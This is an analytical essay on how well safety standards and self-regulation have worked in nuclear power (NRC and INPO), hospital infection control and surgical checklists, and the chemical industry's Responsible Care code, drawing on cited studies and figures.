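Outside analysts consulted by the NRC expected the worst plants to gain the most from regulation of their management. The agency had considered requiring every plant to submit a plan for better organisation and, where necessary, to hire up to 14 more staff. The NRC's *Task I.B* records an estimate that this would cut human errors by 20 per cent in the worst quarter of plants, by 10 per cent in the middle half and not at all in the best quarter, for an average of 10 per cent. These figures were specialists' judgements and were never compared with results, because by January 1987 the NRC had dropped the work, citing the industry's own initiatives and a new preference for regulating performance instead of prescribing methods.

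Some plants later tried to drop the safety groups as well. One application, listed as the NRC's *Forwards LAR 93-08 to license NPF-86*, proposed deleting the requirement for a five-person organisation from a plant's specifications.

### An industry that inspected itself

The NRC had reasons to leave management to the industry. In 1982 it commissioned research to help it design a way to evaluate how well utilities ran their plants. But according to Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), a demand for quantified correlations blocked any formal standard. The industry also resisted inspection of its management as intrusive. In the mid-1980s the NRC deferred to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities had created.

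Some people saw this as surrender. In *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, the watchdog group POGO quotes an NRC commissioner who in 1985 accused the agency's majority of being hostile to its own mission. He also cited the agency's estimate of a roughly 50-50 chance of another severe accident within twenty years. No American power reactor melted down in those twenty years, which is consistent with a 50-50 estimate.

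The utilities founded INPO in December 1979, two months after the presidential commission on Three Mile Island told them to set and police their own standards. The fullest description of how INPO works comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied it after the 2010 spill as a possible model for oil companies. At that time INPO covered 66 sites belonging to 26 utilities and inspected each site every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks on the plant's data, two weeks at the plant and one or two more on the report. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. INPO discouraged box-ticking and did not write its reports as checklists.

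INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president told the 26 chief executives, in a private room, every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO announced only the plants with a 1, an honour that a former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award. Jim von Suskil, a nuclear oversight executive at the power company NRG Energy, told Claims Journal (2010) that peers challenged the executives about what they had done and how they would improve.

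The grades also affected insurance costs. Utilities insured their plants through a mutual company they owned together, which saw INPO's grades and charged lower premiums for the sites with the best grades. The insurer required members to belong to INPO or prove that they had equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever tried to prove equivalence.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how far INPO's power reached. From December 1984 its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep at work. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not respond adequately, INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's recovery plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. The National Commission treats this as the moment when the industry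 learned that INPO had real clout. But INPO had been pressing the company since 1984, and the plant shut down only when the NRC ordered it to.

### Hostages of each other

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews to explain why the utilities paid to inspect one another, which competing companies seldom do. He credited INPO with a large part in transforming nuclear safety. The title refers to the utilities' shared exposure to one another's accidents. A utility that puts off a repair keeps all the money it saves, but if the plant then has a serious accident, the public and the government may turn against every reactor in the country. The other 25 utilities therefore have a strong reason to find out about the delay and insist on the repair. They also have reason to help, and INPO arranged for well-run plants to lend staff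 to struggling ones.

This kind of help could offer a way out of Marcus's vicious cycle. A badly run plant received closer attention from INPO, as it would from the NRC, but from engineers who ran similar plants and did not insist on following written rules to the letter. Nobody appears to have tested whether plants with poor grades improved faster as a result. Shared exposure cannot explain the differences Marcus found, since all 13 of his plants faced the same threat.

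The utilities' motive looks more like a convergent goal than a shared one. The NRC's purpose was to protect the public from radiation, while the utilities needed to keep their reactors open. Federal law limited what they would have to pay for harm to others in an accident, but after 1979 they had a powerful reason to want safe plants because another serious accident would threaten the industry's future. The timing fits this reading, since radiation was as dangerous in 1978 as in 1980, but the utilities set up INPO only after an accident had put their business in danger. Many engineers and some executives no doubt cared about public safety for its own sake, as they presumably had before the accident.

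The two goals conflicted on at least one question, whether to publish plants' grades. People who live near a plant with a grade of 4 would presumably like to know about it, while the utilities had good reason to keep bad news about one plant from damaging the rest. INPO disclosed its grades only to chief executives and site managers, although it met the NRC four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants. This secrecy meant that the public had to trust INPO's judgement without seeing it, but it may also have made staff franker with inspectors, so it is not proof of bad faith.

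INPO's methods may also be hard to transfer to other industries. Shared exposure works best when there are few enough companies to watch one another and the public does not distinguish between them. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, reporting on the National Commission's findings, lists the small number of nuclear sites and owners among the differences that would complicate setting up a similar body for the oil industry.

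### What happened to safety

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reports that the nuclear industry significantly reduced the number of automatic emergency shutdowns over the three decades to about 2010. The industry also cut what the commission calls "collective radiation accident rates" by a factor of six compared with the 1980s. Plants became more efficient over the same period, so the industry did not achieve these improvements by generating less power.

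INPO probably contributed, but it is impossible to say how much. Every utility belonged to it, so there is no group of similar plants outside the scheme to compare them with. In the same years, the NRC was imposing its long list of new requirements and operators were gaining experience with their reactors. The commission says only that INPO "does appear to have helped". The number of unsafe events that plants reported doesn't show how much INPO helped either, because the NRC's change to the reporting rules after 1983 would have lowered the count even if nothing at the plants had improved.

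Some plants also remained in poor condition for years. In 1997 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, examined three plants with long histories of uncorrected safety problems: Millstone in Connecticut, Salem in New Jersey and Cooper in Nebraska. According to its report, quoted in *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*, the owners of Millstone and Salem had shut them down because the plants violated NRC regulations. The investigators chose the three plants because members of Congress were worried about them, so they are not evidence of how common such problems were. But INPO had been inspecting plants for more than a decade by then. Its grades were confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether its inspectors had missed the problems or its pressure had failed to get them fixed.

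## Infection control and surgical checklists in hospitals

Doctors and nurses want their patients to recover, so a body that imposes a safety standard on hospitals rarely has to argue with them about the goal. They are more likely to disagree about what is going wrong, or about whether the proposed measure would help. Researchers have studied two such measures on a large scale, one to reduce infections in intensive care and one to reduce deaths after surgery. Both had striking results in the first hospitals to try them, and governments then pressed other hospitals to adopt them.

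### The Keystone project in Michigan

Intensive care staff can give drugs and monitor a patient through a central line, a tube that runs into a large vein. Bacteria can get into the blood along the tube and cause infections that are sometimes fatal. Hospitals measure these infections per 1,000 catheter-days. One catheter-day is one patient with a line in place for one day, so a unit that always has ten such patients takes 100 days to reach 1,000.

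The Keystone project, whose results were published in 2006, covered more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan. Their average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days. For a unit with ten catheters in use, that is a fall from seven or eight infections every 100 days to one or two.

*Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) lists the five practices that Keystone promoted: washing hands, cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, using full sterile coverings, preferring the vein under the collarbone, and taking out lines that the patient no longer needed. The organisers put these on a checklist and gave units a dedicated equipment trolley. They also ran a broader programme meant to change how staff thought about safety. Hospital staff have a long history of ignoring sound guidelines or following them only in part, which is a reason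 to doubt that the checklist alone deserves the credit it sometimes gets.

Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011) proposed six mechanisms that might explain why Michigan was different:

- Units felt pressure to join and to conform once others had done so.
- Regular contact bound them into a dense network, in which colleagues elsewhere set the norm.
- The organisers recast infections, which many clinicians had accepted as a cost of intensive care, as a social problem that a professional movement could solve.
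- Several interventions, working in different ways, built up a culture of commitment.
- Infection data exerted discipline, since staff could compare their own rate with other units' rates.
- The organisers relied mostly on persuasion but kept some "hard edges", such as the threat of sanctions against laggards.

Much of this depends on what colleagues think of one another, which is close to Kelman's identification. But the theory was developed afterwards, partly by Peter Pronovost, who had led Keystone, and nobody had observed the Michigan units at the time to check whether the mechanisms were operating. The original study also had no comparison group, although later research suggests that the programme's effect was probably real. Deaths in hospital fell more in 95 Keystone hospitals than in 364 others in the surrounding region, though deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. In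 a randomised trial elsewhere, hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend.

### England tries to match it

In 2008 the National Health Service (NHS) announced a national programme modelled on Keystone. A government body, the National Patient Safety Agency, ran it from April 2009 to March 2011 under the name Matching Michigan. Almost every intensive care unit in England took part, including 196 adult units.

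The units joined in four successive groups so that the organisers could compare units already in the programme with those still waiting. The first group of adult units began with an average of 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, less than half Michigan's starting rate. By the end, the average for all the adult units was 1.48, close to Michigan's 1.4. This 60 per cent fall counts as a success on a simple before-and-after comparison, the method used to evaluate Keystone.

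Data from the units waiting to join undermine this account. Each new group started at about the rate that the previous group had reached after its training. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the first group cut its rate from 3.7 to 2.8 while the second group waited. If the second group then started at 2.8, it had reached that rate without the programme. Infections that patients picked up outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, were falling at the same rate.

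The programme may still have done some good. Dixon-Woods and colleagues point out that the waiting units were not true controls, because ideas from the programme could reach them early. Staff who knew their turn was coming may have started to improve before it came. That would make the programme look less effective than it was, but it doesn't explain the fall outside intensive care as easily.

England had copied Keystone's components more closely than the way it worked. A prestigious university and the state's hospital association had led Keystone. They held weekly conference calls for the first six weeks and brought all the units together every six months for workshops lasting a day and a half or two days. Matching Michigan gave each group two training events of a day or less, and staff from different units did not meet again afterwards. It dropped its conference calls because few people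 joined them. The practices were also new to the Michigan units, while in England the Department of Health had made them policy in 2007. Matching Michigan mainly added a recommendation to wear a hat and mask when inserting a line.

### Seventeen units and one programme

While Matching Michigan was running, researchers spent about 910 hours observing 19 intensive care units, chosen to vary in location, size and type of patient. Seventeen of the units were in the programme. The researchers also interviewed 98 staff in the units and telephoned 29 people who had attended the training events. Staff in one unit said the programme had transformed their care. In five it had boosted work already under way, and in eleven it had made little difference.

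This classification is based on what staff said had influenced them, not on how well they followed the rules. Staff in all 19 units, including the two outside the programme, knew the recommended practices and widely used them. Handwashing was consistently good. Some of the eleven low-impact units followed the practices closely, but in others compliance depended on which senior doctor was on duty. One junior doctor described inserting lines with only a pair of gloves because the senior doctor in charge did it that way and would make life miserable for anyone who objected.

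The transformed unit had tried to reduce infections before, with little success, and its staff had not thought they were doing badly. When they began counting for the programme, they found a far higher rate than they expected. A young consultant assembled a team of doctors and nurses and had a senior nurse watch each insertion, because a senior nurse would have the confidence to interrupt. The consultants had nurses watch them too, to show junior doctors that the same rules applied to everybody. The unit's reported infections fell to zero. Its staff described Matching Michigan as the first such programme that belonged to the unit rather than coming from outside, although a consultant elsewhere complained that the same government programme had been "dumped on top of us from above".

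High figures did not always have this effect. In some low-impact units, staff dismissed them as bad data and changed nothing. Showing people evidence from their own workplace is therefore a less reliable way to make them see a problem as their own than it sounds. They have to trust the figures, and somebody with authority has to act on them.

Low figures could also mislead. A unit with an average of seven central lines in use each day has about 210 catheter-days a month. At the first group's starting rate of 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, it should expect 0.78 infections a month. If infections occur independently, nearly half of its months will pass without any, and staff who look at one good month can easily conclude that they have no problem. In any given month, almost two-thirds of the programme's units reported no infections. Many were presumably doing well, but Dixon-Woods and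 colleagues found that some units that were reassured by low figures had not collected the data accurately enough to justify it.

Staff in the low-impact units were more often apathetic or baffled than hostile. They thought they had already dealt with central line infections and could not see why the programme ignored problems they considered more pressing, such as pneumonia in patients on ventilators. In one unit, somebody had crossed out the title on the programme's file and written "Exceeding Michigan". The people whose job was to introduce the programme locally were often not convinced it was needed either.

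The researchers thought that agreement among a unit's senior doctors and nurses was perhaps the strongest influence on its response. Their method may have favoured that conclusion. *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns*, another paper from the same fieldwork, lists 98 interviewees, including 34 consultants and 28 senior nurses but only 8 staff nurses. The visits also showed units at only one point in time, and the researchers could not verify the infection rates that units gave them. Julian Bion, who co-wrote the study, had been the senior clinical lead of Matching Michigan, so he had inside knowledge but also an interest in how the programme came across.

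### The mandate as a lever

The five boosted units had recognised the problem long before the programme reached them. Their leaders wanted further improvements but had met resistance from colleagues. They could use the national programme to ask managers for money, show that the changes had evidence behind them, and tell reluctant doctors that good practice was now compulsory. A senior nurse who had attended the training called Matching Michigan "merely a hook" for things her unit had wanted to do anyway.

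An outside standard can matter even where the organisation, or part of it, has already identified the problem. A nurse may know that a line needs changing, or that a doctor should be wearing a gown, but lack the authority to insist on it. In one hospital, nurses found that they could order junior doctors to put on a gown and mask because the lead consultant supported them. The programme there gave more influence to people in the unit who already shared its aim.

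It could not do this where no such people had influence. Nurses in one unit might hear an enthusiastic consultant praise the programme and then six others dismiss it. Support from hospital executives helped when it brought resources and authority. But some executives only sent e-mails asking why the unit had not submitted its data. One senior nurse said the staff had gone back to ticking boxes and lost interest in how they inserted lines. This resembles the rule-bound response at some of the nuclear plants Marcus studied, except that here it was managers who reduced the standard to its paperwork.

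The study cannot show how much infection the leverage prevented. Leaders in the boosted units credited the programme with part of their progress, but units still waiting to join were improving at the same pace. The boosted units may have used the programme to make changes they would have made a little later by other means.

### What the earlier targets can take credit for

Matching Michigan followed nearly a decade of national pressure on hospitals to reduce infections. From 2001, English hospitals had to report bloodstream infections with MRSA, a bacterium resistant to many antibiotics. A 2006 law gave inspectors new powers, and by 2009 some hospital trusts had agreed to schemes that made part of their income depend on showing compliance. Many staff experienced this pressure as harsh and coercive. One consultant called the consequences of missing a target dire, and some clinicians suspected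 that the government would use Matching Michigan's data to shame them, although the organisers had promised to use it only for learning.

Yet by the time the programme started, practice was mostly good and infections were falling. In the low-impact units, staff who resented being told what to do told the researchers that they had already changed their practices in response to earlier policy initiatives, which had applied the same kind of pressure. This is hard to reconcile with the view that coercion produces only paperwork.

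Staff accounts are the best evidence in the targets' favour, but that evidence is weak. Staff had a reason to stress what they had already achieved, since it was their argument for being left alone. England had no national count of central line infections before 2009, so nobody knows when the fall began or how steep it was. Other influences included the publicity around Keystone and a growing professional consensus that these infections were preventable. In the United States, central line infections began to fall sharply around 1990, well before England had these targets. Every English hospital was under the same national policies, so researchers have no unaffected group for comparison.

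The English case shows that staff can resent a standard and still do what it requires, so their resentment is poor evidence that the standard has failed. The resentment also had a downside, because clinicians who had come to expect coercion from the centre saw Matching Michigan as more of the same and gave it little attention, including in some units that could have gained from it.

The units most neglected the programme's attempt to change how people worked together. Only three of the 17 gave out its safety survey, and only three displayed their infection rates for staff to see. Eight understood that somebody should go through the checklist while a doctor was inserting the line, and only two always did so. After years of national pressure, staff seem to have cleaned their hands and used sterile drapes, but some units were still so hierarchical that a junior doctor could not correct a senior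 one. Units could still reach low infection rates without the cultural measures, so neglecting them may have mattered less than the programme's designers would have expected.

Later figures give a rough idea of what happened after Matching Michigan ended. In *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, Conroy, Mazzella and colleagues (2025) report on a voluntary national surveillance scheme between April 2017 and March 2023. Infections stayed between 1.7 and 2.0 per 1,000 catheter-days for three years, rose to 3.3 in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, and fell to 2.2 by 2022–23. These rates are somewhat higher than Matching Michigan's 1.48, but they cannot be compared directly because Matching Michigan relied on clinicians' judgement of where an infection had come from, while the later scheme applied a formula to the reported data and counted only patients who had been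 in the unit for at least two nights. Only 30 to 38 per cent of England's 243 adult units took part each year, and units that volunteer may well be more careful than others. The figures show no sign that practice collapsed in these units after the national programme ended, but there is little information about the rest.

### What counts as an infection

A maximum infection rate would be a fair standard only if hospitals counted infections the same way. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2012) examined how the 17 Matching Michigan units arrived at their figures and found that, despite standard definitions, they were not measuring the same thing.

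The programme allowed two definitions of infection. Under the stricter one, staff had to take a blood sample from the line and another from elsewhere in the body and find the same organism in both. Many hospital laboratories were not equipped for this, so most reported infections met only the looser definition, which required one positive sample and a doctor's judgement that the line had caused the infection. Doctors based that judgement on different evidence and varied in how readily they sent blood for testing. Units that test less tend to find fewer infections. *What counts?* (Dixon-Woods, 2013) reports that some units left out patients at low risk, such as those who had a line for only a few hours after heart surgery, while others left out unusually complicated patients.

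Depending on which patients are excluded, the same care can produce infection rates that differ by a factor of four. A hypothetical unit with 3 infections in 1,000 catheter-days has a rate of 3.0 per 1,000. If short-stay heart patients account for 400 of those days and none of the infections, excluding them raises the rate to 5.0. If complicated patients account for 200 of the days and 2 of the infections, excluding them instead lowers the rate to 1.25.

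The researchers were partly looking for gaming, the deliberate manipulation of figures, and found little or none. Most of the variation came from ordinary differences in how busy people set up their records and interpreted an ambiguous definition. The Health Foundation's *Lining Up* (2013) concluded that policymakers should be cautious about attaching incentives and penalties to such figures. A hospital could lose money because its doctors test conscientiously. The programme had also promised not to penalise anyone, so the finding on gaming might not hold if penalties were introduced.

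These inconsistencies distort comparisons between hospitals more than they distort the national trend. A unit that counts infections in an unusual but consistent way will still record a fall when infections fall. The trend would be misleading only if units had gradually become stricter about what they counted, which is possible.

### Ontario's surgical checklist

Deaths are much harder to miscount than infections, which makes surgery a somewhat more reliable test. In 2009 researchers reported the results of a 19-item surgical checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO). The surgical team pauses at set points to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. After selected teams in eight countries began using the checklist, their complication rate fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent and their rate of deaths in hospital from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. Hospitals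 around the world quickly adopted the checklist.

The government of Ontario required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, treated this as a natural experiment. They asked every surgical hospital when it had introduced its checklist and could use the records of 101. For each hospital, they compared a three-month period that ended three months before the checklist was introduced with one that began three months after, and they adjusted for differences in patients and procedures.

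There were 109,341 procedures before the change and 106,370 after it. The proportion of patients who died fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of death after the change with the odds before it, was 0.91 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). The interval includes 1, which would mean no change, so the fall could easily be due to chance. The complication rate went from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent (odds ratio 0.97, interval 0.90 to 1.03). Fewer patients had to return unexpectedly to the operating theatre, but more developed blood clots in deep veins. No single hospital had a significant change in its death rate.

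The policy was nearly perfect by the measure the government had chosen. Hospitals reported using the checklist in 92 per cent of operations between April and June 2010 and in at least 98 per cent after that.

### South Carolina's volunteers

In South Carolina, the same kind of checklist seemed to work much better. Haynes and colleagues (2017) studied a voluntary programme there in *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative*. According to *WHO Surgical Safety Checklist reduces postsurgical deaths* (Becker's ASC Review), the organisers invited every hospital in the state to follow twelve steps for introducing the checklist. The fourteen that did so performed about 40 per cent of the state's inpatient surgery. Mathias (2017) gives the death rates for those fourteen and for the state's other 44 hospitals.

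| Hospitals and outcome | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario, 101 hospitals, deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% | −8% |
| Ontario, inpatients only, deaths | 1.71% | 1.58% | −8% |
| Ontario, complications | 3.86% | 3.82% | −1% |
| South Carolina, 14 that completed the programme, deaths | 3.38% | 2.84% | −16% |
| South Carolina, 44 others, deaths | 3.50% | 3.71% | +6% |

The South Carolina figures are for inpatients in 2010 and 2013, so the closest comparison is with Ontario's inpatients. Haynes and colleagues estimated that, after adjustment for risk, deaths in the fourteen hospitals were 22 per cent lower than if they had followed the trend at the other 44. However, more than a quarter of the gap that opened between the groups comes from a rise in deaths at the 44. Declining to complete a checklist programme should not make surgery more dangerous than before. Either deaths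 were rising across the state for some other reason and the fourteen escaped the rise, or something else was going wrong at the 44.

The selection effect is a serious concern here because hospitals had to complete all twelve steps of the programme as well as volunteer for it. Cardiovascular Business describes the comparison group as the hospitals that had not completed the programme by the end of 2013, so it may include some that started and gave up. A hospital whose chief surgeon leaves, or whose managers are dealing with a financial crisis, is unlikely to finish, and its patients may fare worse for the same reasons. The fourteen that finished had kept their leaders' attention on surgical safety for years and would probably have improved in other ways too.

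The researchers' partial answer to this, according to Becker's Hospital Review, was that death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the programme began. That makes it unlikely that the fourteen hospitals were already improving faster, but it does not rule out another change at the same time as the checklist. If a new head of surgery arrived in 2010, introduced the checklist and also replaced two careless surgeons, the study's estimate of the programme's effect would include the effect of replacing the surgeons.

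### Why deaths in Ontario hardly changed

When the South Carolina study came out, Atul Gawande, the surgeon who led the checklist's design, offered one explanation for Ontario's disappointing result. He said in a Harvard press release carried by Medical Xpress (2017) that checklists would not reduce deaths if teams treated them as "just ticking a box". On this view, Ontario imposed the checklist without winning the commitment of the people who had to use it. The near-perfect compliance figures are consistent with this, because the hospitals compiled their own figures, often by having an operating-room nurse record whether the team had completed the list. In one Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, staff fully completed it in only 39 per cent of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete, although Urbach and colleagues warn that this too is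 probably largely a selection effect. Teams may skip items in the emergencies where patients are most likely to die.

Two findings from Ontario count against this explanation. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, which the researchers took as a sign of enthusiasm, did no better than those that adopted it late. And 97 of the 101 hospitals introduced it with an educational programme or some other special effort, so most did more than hand out a form. Neither finding is decisive, because early adopters may only have anticipated the ministry's demand, and an educational programme can be a single lecture. Nobody observed the operating theatres, so Ontario's problem could be either policy–practice decoupling, in which teams ignored the checklist, or means–ends decoupling, in which they used it faithfully to little effect.

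The follow-up may also have been too short. The main analysis covered operations between three and six months after each hospital introduced the checklist, while South Carolina's hospitals had up to three years. If nurses need a year to become comfortable interrupting a surgeon, the Ontario study would mostly have missed the benefit. However, Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods.

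The Ontario researchers reject the suggestion that their study was too small, since it covered more than 200,000 operations. They are right about large effects. Three earlier before-and-after studies, taken together, had found 43 per cent fewer deaths with a checklist, and Ontario's confidence interval excludes a reduction anywhere near that size. But surgery is now so safe that only about 1,500 of the patients died, and the interval still allows anything from a reduction of about 20 per cent to an increase of about 3 per cent. If the small fall they measured were real and due to the checklist, it would save roughly 250 lives a year at Ontario's volume of surgery at the time. "No significant reduction" is therefore accurate, but it does not mean that the checklist had no effect.

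The remaining possibility is that the checklist has a small effect wherever hospitals use it, which the early studies exaggerated. Teams may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching. Hospitals were also more likely to publish their results if deaths fell after they introduced a checklist. Several of the most successful programmes combined the checklist with extensive team training, which Ontario did not formally require, and the training may account for much of their success. Surgical outcomes tend to improve over time anyway, so even Ontario's modest fall may overstate the checklist's effect.

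The simplest explanation seems to be that the checklist has a small effect. This fits Ontario's figures without assuming anything about what teams there believed, and selection could account for much of the difference in South Carolina. But this explanation is hard to distinguish from weak commitment, because a checklist that nobody takes seriously would also have a small effect. Researchers could test the two explanations by introducing the checklist in randomly chosen hospitals and observing how teams used it. Urbach and colleagues thought such a trial feasible, but when they wrote in 2014, no randomised trial had shown that the checklist worked.

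## Responsible Care: a chemical industry code without penalties

If people neglect safety standards because outsiders wrote them, an industry should follow standards more closely when it writes them itself. In October 1989, members of the American chemical industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), ratified their own code, called Responsible Care. It covered pollution, plant safety, transport and relations with neighbours. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop count versions in 45 countries by 2000. For more than a decade, however, the American code had no outside inspectors and, in practice, no penalties.

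### Why the industry wrote a code

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. Like the nuclear utilities, chemical companies could therefore suffer for one another's accidents. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when companies share the damage from a failure, each is also tempted to leave the effort to the others.

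Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found such codes only in industries that the public and government thought untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking in self-control. The chemical industry fitted that description. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) said its purpose was to improve its members' environmental and safety performance and thereby the public's opinion of them.

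The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its 180 or so members, which produced most of the industry's output, had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. This was management-based regulation by a trade association instead of a regulator. The codes specified what a company had to organise but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

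### A velvet glove

Every year each company assessed its own progress and sent the CMA the result, signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the assessment. A member of the CMA's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association said it would expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox wrote.

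The code lacked penalties partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can jointly punish one of their number. The association's board also consisted of executives from the companies it would have had to discipline. Givel, who studied the association's formerly confidential documents, offers a less charitable explanation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger report in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that he concluded Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If that was the aim, outside checks would have been an unwelcome expense.

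A code without penalties might still work. The CMA held thousands of meetings a year, where well-run companies could find the laggards, embarrass them and show them better methods. Managers might also come to accept the code's values as their own. King and Lenox contrast these hopes with two familiar problems in economics. Adverse selection occurs when a scheme attracts the participants its organisers least want. A company with a bad record gains most from a respected label, which makes it look like everybody else and may help persuade a court that it followed accepted practice. Moral hazard occurs when a company makes less effort once the label protects it.

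The Australian Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an early study of Responsible Care, warned that most firms might comply voluntarily only if the rest were forced to.

### Who belonged

King and Lenox studied about 1,500 companies with 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They took their pollution data from the Toxics Release Inventory, to which American plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. The list runs from chlorine gas to food colouring, so pounds of emissions alone would be misleading. King and Lenox therefore weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of accidental spill that triggers an emergency response. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

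They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by size. This way, a company did not look dirty just because it was large or made a product that is hard to make cleanly.

In 1990, 130 of the companies belonged to the programme. Members tended to be larger, more specialised in chemicals and better known than other companies. King and Lenox tested how well known the companies were by asking business students which names they recognised. Members also operated in dirtier branches of the industry, and their plants polluted more than comparable plants in the same branch.

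Adverse selection would produce that pattern, but the pattern does not prove that polluters joined to hide their poor performance. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger count 126 member companies in 1988, before the code was in force, so most of the 1990 members had probably joined an ordinary trade association that later added the code. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, because they knew about the code when they applied. They too polluted more than similar non-members, though by a smaller margin. But the companies that left also polluted more than similar non-members, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving.

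### Whether members improved faster

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but non-members cut their emissions too. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the decline mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

King and Lenox compared members and non-members by how much their yearly rate of improvement changed after 1990. The table shows the change in percentage points, calculated from their estimates. The rows marked "against own record" also adjust for lasting differences between individual companies or plants.

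| Unit compared | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | +10.8 | +1.7 |
| Companies, against own record | +11.9 | +1.1 |
| Plants | +13.1 | +5.7 |
| Plants, against own record | +19.3 | +10.7 |

In all four comparisons, members' improvement sped up less than non-members', and chance would not easily explain the difference. King and Lenox conclude that members were improving no faster than before the code. The company figures fit that conclusion, but the plant figures suggest that members' improvement did speed up, by about half as much as non-members'.

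King and Lenox ran another test using only the years from 1990 to 1996, measuring each company's progress relative to its branch of the industry. Members again improved more slowly than non-members. However, the gap was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for lasting differences between companies, because the adjusted comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left during those years. They therefore claim with some confidence that the code did not help its members, but are more cautious about saying that it made them worse.

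Their data could have other explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. King and Lenox also suggest that the code may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps because campaigners focused on companies without the label. In that case, comparing members with non-members would hide the good that Responsible Care did.

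### Correcting for who joins

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought King and Lenox had not dealt adequately with the selection effect. If the code's members were the companies that found it hardest to cut pollution, their slow progress would be weak evidence about the code's effect. They also distrusted the output figures that King and Lenox had used to estimate the size of plants in earlier years, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20 per cent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

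The researchers' solution was to look for reasons a company might join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. Suppose Dow Chemical faces strict local regulators in New Jersey and has to clean up its plant there. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, and it brings Dow's Louisiana plant into the programme too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. If the code works, the Louisiana plant should become cleaner than similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join. The method assumes that Dow does not send the New Jersey engineers' new techniques to Louisiana. Statistical checks found no sign of a problem, but they cannot prove the assumption.

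Their working paper covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and measured toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. Before any adjustment, this measure fell by 11.8 per cent a year for members and 2.6 per cent for non-members. Once they adjusted for the plants' characteristics, their earlier pollution and their owners' reasons for joining, the members' advantage disappeared. The estimated effect of membership lay between a 2 per cent reduction and a 12 per cent increase. They found a statistically significant reduction at only about 1 per cent of members' plants.

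The same economists later estimated, from a larger sample of 3,278 plants, that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Whether the estimates show harm, and how much, therefore depends on the sample and the method. Neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average.

The code may have worked better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, examined accidents that caused at least one death or three hospital admissions, and their published work on the subject found that members' safety improved. A plausible reason is that accidents cost the companies themselves an estimated $3 billion to $5 billion a year across the industry. A manager who cares only about profit has good reason to prevent an explosion, but much less to reduce a legal emission that drifts over the neighbours. If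 so, the code worked where its aims matched the members' own.

### After the auditors arrived

The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, replaced the old codes with a new management system in the early 2000s. From 2005, members also had to get certification from an outside auditor. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had helped the programme to "achieve its promise".

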